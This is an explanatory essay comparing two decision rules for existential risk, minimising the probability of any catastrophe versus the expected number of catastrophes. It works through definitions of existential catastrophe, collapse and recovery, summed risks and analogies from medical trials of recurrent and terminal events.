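# Minimising the probability of catastrophe or the expected number of catastrophes: decision rules for existential risk

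## The two rules and the ideas they rest on

Someone who wants to guard against catastrophe can try to minimise either the probability of at least one catastrophe or the expected number of catastrophes, which is the average number across possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. The two quantities are equal for a single danger that can strike only once. They can differ when there are several dangers or when one danger can strike repeatedly, and an act that lowers the probability of at least one catastrophe can then raise the expected number. The choice between them affects how to add up dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts, and which of them to reduce first.

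### Risk and catastrophe

The word "risk" can refer to either a probability or an expected number. Of the technical senses listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the oldest numerical one is the probability of an unwanted event. For example, the risk that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%. In a newer sense, risk is the probability multiplied by a measure of severity, commonly the number of deaths, which gives the expected number of deaths. A study of nuclear reactor safety brought this usage into risk analysis in 1975, and many disciplines now treat it as standard.

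A danger can seem negligible when judged by its probability but serious when judged by its expected death toll. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers a process with a 2-in-100-million chance of killing six billion people. Most people would ignore a probability that small in daily life, but here the expected number of deaths is 120. The paper argues that for anyone averse to risk, the gamble is at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people.

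In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher Stefánsson treats a risk as a pair of a positive probability and an outcome that the decision-maker considers worse than the status quo. Russian roulette with one loaded chamber in six is the pair (1/6, death). A catastrophic risk is then a positive probability of a catastrophic outcome, which leaves open what makes an outcome catastrophic.

The number of deaths does not determine whether an event is a catastrophe. The Kaprun train accident in Austria killed 155 people, and the regional governor called it a catastrophe. Road accidents killed 552 people in Austria in 2010, but few people would call them a catastrophe. Stefánsson compares several definitions that handle such cases differently. The philosopher Martin Peterson calls an outcome catastrophic for an agent if its desirability, by that agent's own measure, is at or below some threshold. The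 jurist Richard Posner requires a harm so great and sudden that it seems "discontinuous with the flow of events that preceded it", which fits the train accident better than the steady toll of road deaths.

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney compares risks, whereas Peterson and Posner classify outcomes. Write (p, k) for a probability p of k deaths. Keeney defines (p, k) as more catastrophic than (p′, k′) when the expected deaths are equal, so that pk = p′k′, and k is larger than k′. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is therefore more catastrophic than one certain death. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) generalises this idea to a wider spread of possible losses. It also reviews studies of how people respond to social risks, and finds more evidence against a preference for the narrower spread than in favour of it when the average loss is the same. Common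 opinion therefore does not readily settle whether concentrated harm is worse than scattered harm.

Counting catastrophes also requires deciding where one ends and the next begins. Stefánsson points out that, on the threshold definition, this depends on how we divide the world into outcomes. If a higher speed limit leads to 155 extra road deaths over four months, those deaths are plausibly one outcome of one policy, and perhaps one catastrophe. If they don't result from a single decision, they look more like many separate outcomes, none of them catastrophic. Similarly, a drought that causes famine in two neighbouring countries might count as one catastrophe or two, but at least one has happened either way. To that extent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is less sensitive than the expected number to how we divide outcomes, though grouping small harms together can still create a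 catastrophe where a finer division would give none.

Since 2022 the U.S. Code has defined "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Philosophers usually define an existential catastrophe more broadly, to include both premature extinction and the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. "Catastrophe" alone is wider still and covers any event that does very large, widespread harm, whether or not civilisation recovers.

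### Decision rules, expected value and expected utility

A decision rule ranks acts by their possible outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a decision in terms of acts, which an agent can do; states, which are features of the world outside the agent's control; and outcomes, which result from an act and a state together. Taking an umbrella is an act, rain is a state, and staying dry but having to carry the umbrella is an outcome.

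The simplest way to combine outcomes with probabilities is to calculate an expected value, by multiplying each possible amount by its probability and adding the results. The expected value need not be an amount that can occur. For example, the expected value of a fair die roll is 3.5.

Expected amounts of money can be a poor guide to choice, as the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738. Take a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, so a price of 9,000 looks like a bargain. Bernoulli thought the purchase sensible for a rich man and foolish for a pauper, because each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. To allow for this, decision theorists replace the amount of money with a utility, a number that measures how good or how strongly preferred an outcome is. The expected utility of an act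 A is the sum, over every possible outcome o, of the probability of o given A times the utility of o:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The orthodox view of rational choice under uncertainty is that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

Suppose that the probability of rain is 0.6, and that a walker assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 5 to staying dry with one, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, because the walker stays dry whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has one of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 =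 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home.

The burdened walk sits halfway between the worst outcome and the best on the first scale, but only a third of the way up on the second. The distances between outcomes therefore matter as well as their ranking. For the same reason, people who agree that two catastrophes are worse than one can still disagree about what to do if they disagree about how much worse two are.

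### How a small chance of disaster can decide a choice

The result of an expected-utility calculation can depend on an event that will almost certainly not happen. Broome (2013), in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, gives the example of a fire extinguisher. Suppose a house has a 1-in-1,000 chance of catching fire, a fire would reduce its owner's utility by 50,000 units, and an extinguisher would prevent the whole loss. The extinguisher is worth 50 units in expectation. If its price is equivalent to 20 units, the owner should buy it, even though 999 owners in 1,000 will never use theirs.

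Broome's subject is climate change. Scientists tend to report the most likely amount of warming, but over half of the estimates he cites give a probability of more than 5% that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually raise temperatures by more than six degrees Celsius. Warming on that scale could cause the human population to collapse, and possibly to go extinct.

Whether such an unlikely outcome should govern policy depends on how bad it would be. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a catastrophe that would kill billions of people means tens of millions of expected deaths, which is roughly the toll Broome expects from the climate change that is likely to happen anyway. Counted in deaths alone, the unlikely catastrophe does not outweigh the likely harm. It could do so because of the people who would never be born, whom Broome conservatively puts at tens of trillions if humanity dies out within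 the next few thousand years. But many people believe that adding people to the world is neither good nor bad in itself, and on that view the absence of these future people is no loss. Someone has to judge whether it is a loss before a decision rule can take it into account.

### The probability rule and the count rule

Let N be the number of catastrophes in the period under consideration. Each act has its own probabilities for N = 0, N = 1, N = 2 and so on. Two decision rules use these probabilities differently.

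- The probability rule: choose the act with the lowest probability that at least one catastrophe happens, written P(N≥1).
- The count rule: choose the act with the lowest expected number of catastrophes, written E[N].

Spelled out, the two quantities have the same ingredients and different weights:

P(N≥1) = P(N=1) + P(N=2) + P(N=3) + …

E[N] = 1 × P(N=1) + 2 × P(N=2) + 3 × P(N=3) + …

Under the probability rule, a future with three catastrophes counts no more than a future with one, whereas under the count rule it counts three times as much. The probability rule is closely related to maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

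Both rules treat every catastrophe as equally bad and ignore an act's other effects, good or bad. Stefánsson notes that an expected-utility maximiser would accept some sufficiently small probability of human extinction in exchange for a 0.1% rise in world income. Taken literally, the probability rule would forbid any increase in the probability of catastrophe, and the count rule any increase in the expected number of catastrophes, however large the gain in income. The rules make most sense for comparing acts that are otherwise much alike.

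The expected number of catastrophes can differ from the probability of at least one. Suppose two fair coins are tossed independently, and each tails stands for a catastrophe. Of the four equally likely results, one contains no catastrophe, two contain a single catastrophe, and one contains two catastrophes. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, and the probability of at least one is 75%. The two 50% risks add up to 100%, even though there is a 25% chance of no catastrophe, because the sum counts the double catastrophe twice, whereas the probability of at least one counts it once.

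Stefánsson gives a version with people instead of coins, in which Ann and Bob are the only doctors in a remote village and each of four options puts one or both of them in danger. He uses the case to examine the conflict between avoiding catastrophe and equality, but it also distinguishes the probability of at least one death from the expected number of deaths.

| Option | What happens | Expected deaths | Probability of at least one death |
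|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exactly one of them dies, with equal chances | 1 | 100% |
| B | Both die or neither does, with equal chances | 1 | 50% |
| C | Ann dies for certain | 1 | 100% |
| D | Each has an independent 50% chance of dying | 1 | 75% |

A rule that minimises expected deaths ranks the four equally, while one that minimises the probability of any death selects B, where the village may lose both doctors at once. On Keeney's definition, B is more catastrophic than A. B has a low probability of any death only because its deaths occur together, which is the outcome that someone who fears losing both doctors wants to avoid.

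Small changes can turn indifference into a conflict between the two rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk describes a choice between exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so minimising expected deaths favours endangering the single person. But if the hundred risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the hundred dies is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, compared with 90% for the single person. Minimising the probability of any death therefore favours spreading the risk over the hundred.

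When we consider catastrophes instead of deaths, much depends on whether they can recur. UN News (2026) reported that famine struck both Gaza and parts of Sudan in 2025, the first time that the annual report on food crises had recorded two separate famines in one year. Recording only whether a famine occurred would make 2025 look the same as a year with one famine, so there is reason to count disasters of this kind. Human extinction can happen only once, and it rules out every later catastrophe. A decision-maker who faces both kinds of danger needs to know whether to minimise the probability of at least one catastrophe or the expected number, and when the choice between them changes what to do.

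## Catastrophes that end everything and catastrophes that do not

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, describes the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal, depending on whether the victims can recover, which gives six types of risk.

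People can recover from an endurable disaster, or at least cope with it, even if it causes great destruction. A terminal disaster leaves its victims "either annihilated or irreversibly crippled", with far less chance of living as they would wish. Death is terminal for one person, but so are severe permanent brain damage and a lifetime in prison. Genocide and permanent enslavement are terminal for a whole people.

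Bostrom calls a risk "existential" if it is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover. Whether a catastrophe is terminal depends on whose future we are considering. Such a war or empire could still be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups, and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan might be terminal for some cities without being an existential risk.

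### Two senses of "terminal"

A life sentence in prison is terminal in Bostrom's sense, but the prisoner can still suffer further misfortunes, such as falling ill or losing a friend. The word "terminal" can therefore cover two separate properties. A catastrophe ends the count if no further catastrophe can happen after it, and it ends the value if nobody can gain anything of value after it. In what follows, a terminal catastrophe does both, and a non-terminal catastrophe does neither. When every possible catastrophe ends the count, at most one can happen, so the expected number of catastrophes equals the probability of catastrophe and the two rules agree.

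Some catastrophes have only one of the two properties, or have them only from a certain point of view.

| Catastrophe | Can another catastrophe follow? | Can much value follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction with no successor | No | No |
| Permanent worldwide tyranny | Yes | No |
| Collapse with a 90% chance of recovery | Yes | Yes, if civilisation recovers |
| Human extinction, then another intelligent species | Yes | Perhaps |
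| Loss of one civilisation among many | Only elsewhere | Only elsewhere |

A permanent tyranny could leave little of value in the world, yet its subjects could still face plagues and asteroid impacts. If they later died out, their extinction would be, under the count rule, a second catastrophe as bad as the tyranny, even though most of the value had already gone. If life under the regime were bad enough, extinction might not be a loss. By contrast, a world government might seize power violently, then prevent every later disaster and allow its subjects fairly good lives. Its takeover would be the last catastrophe, but the future would still have value.

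One way Bostrom suggests estimating humanity's chance of success is to add up the probabilities of the existential disasters and subtract the total from one. The total is too high if two disasters can happen in the same future, because that future is counted twice. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a permanent tyranny and a 20% chance of premature extinction, and that 5% of futures contain a tyranny followed by extinction. The chance of success is then 75%, not 70%.

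Human extinction may not end everything if another intelligent species could evolve afterwards. That species might build a civilisation of great value, and might lose it in turn. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a discussion of the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, points out that the definition covers the potential of humanity or its "descendants", not only that of *Homo sapiens*. A species that evolved separately after our extinction would not be a descendant in the ordinary sense. Whether its achievements would make up for the loss of ours is a matter of judgement.

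Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that the extinction of life on Earth would still be an existential catastrophe if an unrelated alien civilisation survived elsewhere, because what matters is the absolute amount of value lost, not the proportion of all the value in the universe. Each civilisation can therefore treat its own destruction as terminal. But an impartial observer of 1,000 independent civilisations, each with a 1% chance of destruction, should expect ten to be destroyed, and the probability of at least one loss is above 99.99%. Halving the risk to every civilisation would save five on average but leave the probability of at least one loss above 99%, so the observer would do better to follow the count rule.

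### What makes a catastrophe existential

The strict sense of "terminal" is narrower than "existential", so whether an existential catastrophe can happen twice depends on how the term is defined. Greaves examines four approaches to defining it, based on extinction, loss of actual value, loss of expected value, and loss of potential.

Humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so a definition based on extinction has to specify that the extinction is premature. It also would not matter in itself if our descendants evolved into a different species. Greaves therefore refines the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Such an extinction can happen only once, unless intelligence evolves again. She objects that this definition omits outcomes that may be about as bad. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, a much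 smaller population might live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world, or extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

To include these outcomes, Greaves defines the value of humanity's future as the value the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. An event can then be an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of that value, even if humanity survives. This definition is of little use to people who think that the absence of future generations is no loss, and she leaves open what they should use instead.

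If the definition refers to the value actually lost, nobody can be sure at the time whether an existential catastrophe has happened. A dictatorship that looks permanent might fall within a few years. Trivial acts can also qualify, since helping someone across the road might affect which people are later born and so bring about a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later. Greaves finds it a little strange to call the help an existential catastrophe, but allows that this may be the right verdict. The example causes more trouble for the count rule, because the help and the takeover would count as two existential catastrophes although there was only one loss.

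A definition based on expected value avoids much of this difficulty, since nobody could have predicted the effect of helping someone across the road. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, proposed a definition of this kind, and Greaves prefers it too. Let E be the expected value of the world's future before an event C, let E_C be the expected value if C happened, and let E_X be the expected value if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. On her account, C is an existential catastrophe if

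E − E_C > α(E − E_X)

where α is a large fraction, such as 50% or 90%.

Suppose E is 100 and E_X is 0. A dictatorship takes over the world, and its subjects have a 1% chance of overthrowing it and fully restoring humanity's prospects. If the future is worth nothing unless they succeed, E_C is 1. The takeover destroys 99% of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe even though humanity could recover. If the subjects do succeed, Greaves suggests describing the result as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. A second dictatorship could then take over and cause the same loss again, so existential catastrophes can recur on this definition.

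The number of existential catastrophes also depends on how we calculate E_C. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has used powerful AI to make itself permanent. Only its inner circle knows this, and the rest of humanity hopes to overthrow it until they discover the truth. If we calculate E_C by conditioning, which means updating our probabilities on the news that C has happened, the discovery greatly lowers the expected value of the future, so it counts as a second existential catastrophe after the takeover. Greaves prefers to say that the discovery is only evidence of a catastrophe. She therefore uses "counterfactual imaging", which considers what an event would cause and ignores what it would reveal. The discovery would not cause the dictatorship to be permanent, so only the takeover counts.

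She also requires permanence. Without this condition, a brief episode of suffering could qualify if it were large enough. In her example, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in constant torture, but they have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. The loss of expected value could equal that from extinction, and a second sadist could do the same.

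Permanence alone does not limit the number of existential catastrophes to one. Suppose one event permanently reduces the value of the future from 100 to 10, and another later reduces it from 10 to 1. Each destroys 90% of what was left, so both satisfy the inequality if we recalculate E before each event. The count rule gives them equal weight, although the first destroys 90 units and the second destroys 9. If we instead measured both losses against the original 100, only the first would be large enough. With that fixed baseline and α of at least 50%, two permanent losses of the required size would together exceed the future's entire original value, so both could occur only if the future became worse than extinction.

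Most writers on existential risk, including Bostrom, refer instead to humanity's "potential", and Greaves considers three readings of the word. Potential might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. But that future would still be possible under a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow, so the dictatorship would not reduce potential in this sense. Potential might instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity always acted as well as it could. This reading also excludes cases it should include, since many scenarios are catastrophic precisely because we do not expect humanity to act well. The third reading equates potential with expected value, which is the same as the previous definition and allows existential catastrophes to recur.

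### Collapse and the chance of recovery

A collapse of civilisation can lead to a terminal outcome even if it is not terminal itself. Bostrom classes a collapse as existential if the survivors never regain today's level of technology. They might fail because earlier generations had used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to extract, but surviving records of our technology could make rebuilding easier.

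We can express the danger as a product:

terminal risk through collapse = probability of collapse × probability of no recovery, given collapse

Strictly speaking, this product measures existential risk, because survivors who never rebuild could still lead worthwhile lives and suffer further catastrophes. It measures terminal risk if we treat permanent stagnation as equivalent to extinction. This approximation is reasonable over very long periods, because people without advanced technology could not deflect an asteroid or settle another planet, and would probably die out much sooner than people who could.

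*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction in a similar way. A disaster must begin to cause damage, then reach a global scale, and then reach everyone. The corresponding layers of defence are prevention, response and resilience. The probability of extinction is the probability that prevention fails, multiplied by the probability that response fails given that prevention has failed, multiplied by the probability that resilience fails given that both have failed. In a collapse followed by recovery, prevention and response fail but resilience prevents extinction.

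In a comment on Todd's *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024), Ord gave rough figures for dangers such as nuclear war and supervolcanic eruptions. His working assumption was that a collapse of civilisation was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, with a 90% chance of recovery. If the probability of direct extinction is 1 in 1,000, the probability of collapse is then 1 in 100, and that of collapse without recovery is 1 in 1,000. Including collapse therefore roughly doubled his estimates for a number of risks. He did not include a danger's effect on other risks, such as the harm that the threat of nuclear war could do even if no war broke out.

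The doubling depends heavily on the chance of recovery. If collapse is ten times as likely as direct extinction and the chance of recovery is 99%, including collapse adds only a tenth to the estimate. If the chance of recovery is 50%, the total is six times the direct risk.

Other participants in the discussion disagreed with Ord about both parts of the calculation. One critic put the annual probability of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, and inferred that Ord's figure for direct extinction was more than 800,000 times as high. Even if direct extinction is that unlikely, collapse without recovery could be much more likely. If the annual probability of collapse were one in a million and the chance of recovery were 90%, the annual probability of collapse without recovery would be one in ten million, more than 10,000 times the critic's figure for direct extinction.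 Anyone who dismisses the whole risk must therefore also believe that permanent collapse is extremely unlikely, as the critic does.

The same critic argued that even the effects of human extinction would probably not be permanent, because another intelligent species could evolve. The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs happened 66 million years ago. The critic doubled that interval and assumed that, after a similar disaster, the waiting time for another intelligent species would follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 132 million years. If the Earth remains habitable for another billion years, as the critic also assumed, the probability that no such species evolves in time is e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%.

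This figure depends heavily on its assumptions. In a separate exchange with the critic, another writer suggested that the Earth would stay habitable for intelligent life for only 100 to 500 million years. With the same waiting time, the probability that no intelligent species evolves in time rises to between about 2% and 47%. The 66 million years before humans appeared are also weak evidence about how long a second intelligent species would take to evolve, or whether one would evolve at all. Bostrom points out that we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligent life had evolved even if life on most similar planets died out first.

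The dispute about collapses that some people survive was over what recovery would achieve. Ord thought that rebuilding would be easier and faster the second time. A second critic replied that old blueprints would help a new civilisation get only as far as the previous one had, and that many would be little use without the same resources. Computers, for instance, might need a very different design in a world without cheap plastics. A civilisation might regain modern technology and still have a worse chance of getting safely beyond it.

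This objection matters even if the chance of recovery really is 90%. Suppose that, without a collapse, civilisation has a 20% chance of eventually failing for good. If it does collapse, and recovery would fully restore its prospects, the chance of permanent failure becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%, so the collapse adds 8 percentage points. If the rebuilt civilisation would instead have a 30% chance of failing, the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37%, and the collapse adds 17 points. The second critic also expected repeated collapses to drain resources faster than surviving knowledge could compensate. If so, a second collapse would do more lasting damage than the first, and a rule that gave every collapse the same weight would underestimate that damage.

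## When the two quantities agree and when they differ

The probability of at least one catastrophe can never exceed the expected number of catastrophes. The two quantities give the same weight to futures with one catastrophe or none, and the expected number gives more weight to all the others, so

P(N≥1) ≤ E[N]

The gap comes from futures with more than one catastrophe. A future with two adds its probability to E[N] one more time than to P(N≥1), a future with three adds it two more times, and so on:

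E[N] − P(N≥1) = P(N=2) + 2 × P(N=3) + 3 × P(N=4) + …

There is a simpler way to write this sum. A future with four catastrophes has at least two, at least three and at least four, so its probability forms part of P(N≥2), P(N≥3) and P(N≥4). Adding those terms includes it three times, as the formula requires. Therefore

E[N] − P(N≥1) = P(N≥2) + P(N≥3) + P(N≥4) + …

None of the terms on the right can be negative, and none can be larger than P(N≥2). The gap is therefore zero exactly when P(N≥2) is zero, that is, when a second catastrophe is impossible. This condition holds if we count only terminal catastrophes. If we also count famines, the two quantities can differ, because a famine can come before an extinction.

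The two rules are certain to agree only if a second catastrophe is impossible under every available act. In other cases, it helps to write the expected number as a product:

E[N] = P(N≥1) × average number of catastrophes in futures that have at least one

An act might halve the probability of any catastrophe but triple the average number of catastrophes when at least one occurs. The expected number would then rise by half, so the act would be better under the probability rule but worse under the count rule.

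### Adding up separate risks

If two independent dangers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.02 and the probability of at least one is 0.0199. The difference, 0.0001, is the probability that both dangers cause one. For any two independent risks with probabilities p and q, the difference is p × q, which is tiny when both are small.

When there are many independent risks, the expected number of catastrophes is close to the probability of at least one only if the sum of the risks is small, as well as each individual risk. Ten independent risks of 8% give an expected number of 0.8, but the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.92^10, or about 57%. A thousand independent risks of 0.8% give an expected number of 8 and a probability above 99.9%.

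Summed risk is the sum of the probabilities that each source of risk, taken alone, would cause a catastrophe. For non-terminal catastrophes, it equals the expected number as long as no catastrophe changes the chance of another. For terminal catastrophes, it can be larger than the expected number, because the first catastrophe prevents all the others.

Suppose three independent sources each have a 40% chance of causing human extinction if nothing else does so first. The three risks sum to 1.2, but extinction can happen only once, so the expected number of extinctions cannot exceed 1. The probability of survival is 0.6^3 = 21.6%, so the probability of extinction is 78.4% and the expected number of extinctions is 0.784.

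If the three sources would strike in a fixed order, the first causes extinction in 40% of futures. The second can do so only in the remaining 60%, and does in 24% of all futures. The third does so in 14.4%, which brings the total to 78.4%. The other 41.6 percentage points of the summed risk come from disasters that would have caused extinction if an earlier one had not already done so. A rule that minimises the summed risk of extinction is therefore neither the probability rule nor the count rule.

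### Catastrophes with a common cause

The two rules can recommend opposite acts when catastrophes would occur together under one act but independently under the other. Suppose act A carries a 1% chance of a single event that would cause ten non-terminal catastrophes, while act B carries ten independent 0.8% risks, each of one non-terminal catastrophe.

| | Act A | Act B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least one catastrophe | 1% | 7.7% |
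| Probability of at least two | 1% | 0.28% |
| Average number, if there are any | 10 | 1.04 |
| Expected number | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The probability rule chooses A and the count rule chooses B. With A held fixed, the rules disagree whenever each of B's ten risks has a probability between about 0.1% and 1%. Which act is better depends on whether the loss function assigns ten catastrophes ten times the loss of one.

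Real catastrophes often have connected causes. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt lists wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labour that each killed at least 0.1% of the world's population. According to the leading theory of the Black Death, a changing climate in Asia drove rodents towards populated areas, while famines brought on by the Little Ice Age left Europeans more vulnerable to disease. Famine also led to the unrest that started the Taiping Rebellion in China, and the rebellion caused further famine and disease. Steinhardt's data include it twice, as a war and as a famine.

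He concludes that prevention should address such upstream causes as well as the immediate ones. This advice matters much more under the count rule than under the probability rule. Suppose a society faces the risks of both act A and act B, independently of each other, and can remove either A's common cause or one of B's ten separate risks. Removing the common cause lowers the probability of at least one catastrophe by 0.92 percentage points, and removing the separate risk lowers it by 0.74 points, so the two options differ little under the probability rule. But the common cause accounts for 0.10 expected catastrophes and the separate risk for only 0.008, so removing the common cause is more than twelve times as valuable under the count rule.

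### The rate of catastrophes since 1500

Over a long period, the expected number can keep rising after the probability has almost stopped. Steinhardt counts 51 catastrophes since 1500 and gives the rate as 0.11 a year, although 51 in a little over five centuries is closer to 0.10. If catastrophes happen independently at a constant rate r, the expected number over t years is rt, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−rt). With his figure of 0.11, the results are:

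| Period | Expected number | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.11 | 10.4% |
| 10 years | 1.1 | 66.7% |
| 25 years | 2.75 | 93.6% |
| 50 years | 5.5 | 99.6% |
| 100 years | 11 | 99.998% |

For rarer catastrophes, the two quantities stay close over longer periods. Steinhardt estimates that events which kill 10% of humanity within a decade happen at a rate of 0.002 a year. He multiplies this by 25 years to get a probability of about 5%. Strictly, the product is the expected number of events, 0.05, but the probability of at least one is nearly the same, at 4.9%. Over 1,000 years, the same multiplication gives 2, which cannot be a probability. The probability of at least one such event would be about 86%.

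A constant rate is a rough assumption. Steinhardt suspects that records of earlier centuries are less complete, which would make the true rate higher. But his data contain nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century and one of each in the second half, so the rate may have fallen. Bunching also affects the probability of at least one catastrophe. If catastrophes always came in pairs and their overall rate stayed at 0.11 a year, the expected number over ten years would still be 1.1, but that probability would fall from 67% to 42%.

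When at least one catastrophe is almost certain, following the probability rule can lead to a poor choice. Suppose one policy would halve the rate of catastrophes for the next century, and another has a 1% chance of preventing every catastrophe and a 99% chance of achieving nothing. The first reduces the expected number from 11 to 5.5 but leaves a 99.6% probability of at least one. The second reduces the expected number only to 10.9 but lowers the probability to 99.0%. Someone following the probability rule would therefore choose the second policy, which will almost certainly achieve nothing, over one that would prevent five or six catastrophes on average.

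### When extinction lowers the expected number

The count rule goes wrong in a different way when both terminal and non-terminal catastrophes are possible. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a non-terminal catastrophe in each of the next ten centuries, and a probability q that humanity goes extinct at the start of the second. The first century contributes 0.5 to the expected number. Extinction counts as one catastrophe, so it contributes q. The other nine centuries contribute 4.5 if humanity survives to see them, which has a probability of 1 − q. The total is

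E[N] = 0.5 + q + 4.5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 3.5q

If q rises from 10% to 50%, the expected number falls from 4.65 to 3.25, so the count rule favours making extinction five times as likely. It ranks certain extinction higher still, with an expected number of 1.5.

In general, extinction lowers the expected number of catastrophes whenever the survivors would otherwise face more than one further catastrophe on average. At 0.11 catastrophes a year, the average reaches one after about nine years. Steinhardt puts the rate of events that kill at least 1% of humanity within a decade at 0.02 a year, and at that rate the average reaches one after 50 years. The count rule can therefore favour extinction even over quite short periods.

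The probability rule narrowly avoids this result. The chance of getting through all ten centuries without a catastrophe is (1 − q)/1,024, so raising q from 10% to 50% raises the probability of at least one catastrophe only from 99.91% to 99.95%. If the act that raises q to 50% also cuts the non-terminal risk in the first century from 50% to 5%, the probability of at least one catastrophe falls slightly below its original value, so the probability rule accepts the extra risk of extinction too.

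### The same problem in medical trials

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when a disease sends patients to hospital repeatedly and some of them die. A treatment that kills patients can reduce admissions, because patients who die cannot be readmitted. Conversely, Fang, Zhao and Li (2026) point out in *Doubly robust estimation of while-alive estimands in individually-randomized and cluster-randomized trials* that a simple count of admissions penalises a treatment that keeps patients alive for longer.

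Some older methods for analysing recurrent events treated a patient's death as if the patient had left the study. This overestimates the number of events, because it includes some that could have happened only if the patient had lived. Ghosh and Lin (2002), in *Marginal regression models for recurrent and terminal events*, instead modelled the average number of events that patients actually experience, with none possible after death. Summed risk overcounts in a similar way when it includes extinctions that could have happened only if humanity had survived an earlier one.

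Ghosh and Lin applied their method to a bladder cancer trial in which the drug thiotepa reduced the average number of tumour recurrences by about 40%. Twelve of the 38 patients on thiotepa died, compared with 11 of the 48 on a placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because people who live longer tend to have more recurrences, Ghosh and Lin recommend examining deaths and recurrences together. They consider it harder to judge a treatment that reduces recurrences but increases deaths. Their model describes both effects but includes no rule for weighing one against the other.

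A decision rule for catastrophes has to weigh extinction against other catastrophes. We could give extinction a larger weight, divide the number of catastrophes by the time humanity survives, or compare options by extinction risk first. Medical statisticians have tried versions of all three approaches.

### Weighting catastrophes by loss

If extinction counts as much as L non-terminal catastrophes, the expected total in the ten-century example becomes

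0.5 + Lq + 4.5 × (1 − q) = 5 + (L − 4.5)q

A higher risk of extinction now makes the total worse if L is greater than 4.5. But the weight needed grows with the length of the period. Over 100 centuries with the same risks, L would have to exceed 49.5, so any fixed weight fails if the period is long enough.

We can avoid this problem by basing the weight on what extinction would destroy. Suppose a century of civilisation is worth v, and a non-terminal catastrophe reduces that value by c. Extinction at the start of the second century destroys the remaining nine centuries, worth 9v in total, but prevents 4.5 expected catastrophes, which would have reduced that total by 4.5c. It is a net loss if v is greater than c/2, however many centuries remain. The original count rule leaves out v, so it counts only what is bad about the future. People who think the absence of future generations is no loss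 would have to base the weight on something else, such as the harm to those alive at the time of extinction.

Mao and Lin (2016), in *Semiparametric regression for the weighted composite endpoint of recurrent and terminal events*, developed a medical version of this approach, which adds up deaths and other events, weighted by type. The choice of weights can be contentious. Duoerkongjiang, Zapf and colleagues (2026), in *Methods for analyzing recurrent and terminal events considering composite and competing endpoints*, reanalysed a trial of early treatment for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Their weighted analyses gave a cardiovascular death a weight of 1, a stroke 0.8, and a hospital admission for worsening heart failure 0.5, so two admissions counted the same as one cardiovascular death, and two strokes counted as worse.

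Counting death as one more event also gives it a weight, the same as that of any other event. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion of clinically interpretable treatment effect measures* (2020) finds no clear clinical meaning in a total that treats a death and a hospital admission as equal. The count rule likewise treats extinction and a recoverable catastrophe as equal.

### Counting catastrophes per century survived

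Another way to stop rewarding early death is to divide the expected number of events by the expected time alive, which gives a "while-alive" rate. Fang and colleagues define one version and note that it does not favour a treatment merely because it shortens patients' lives.

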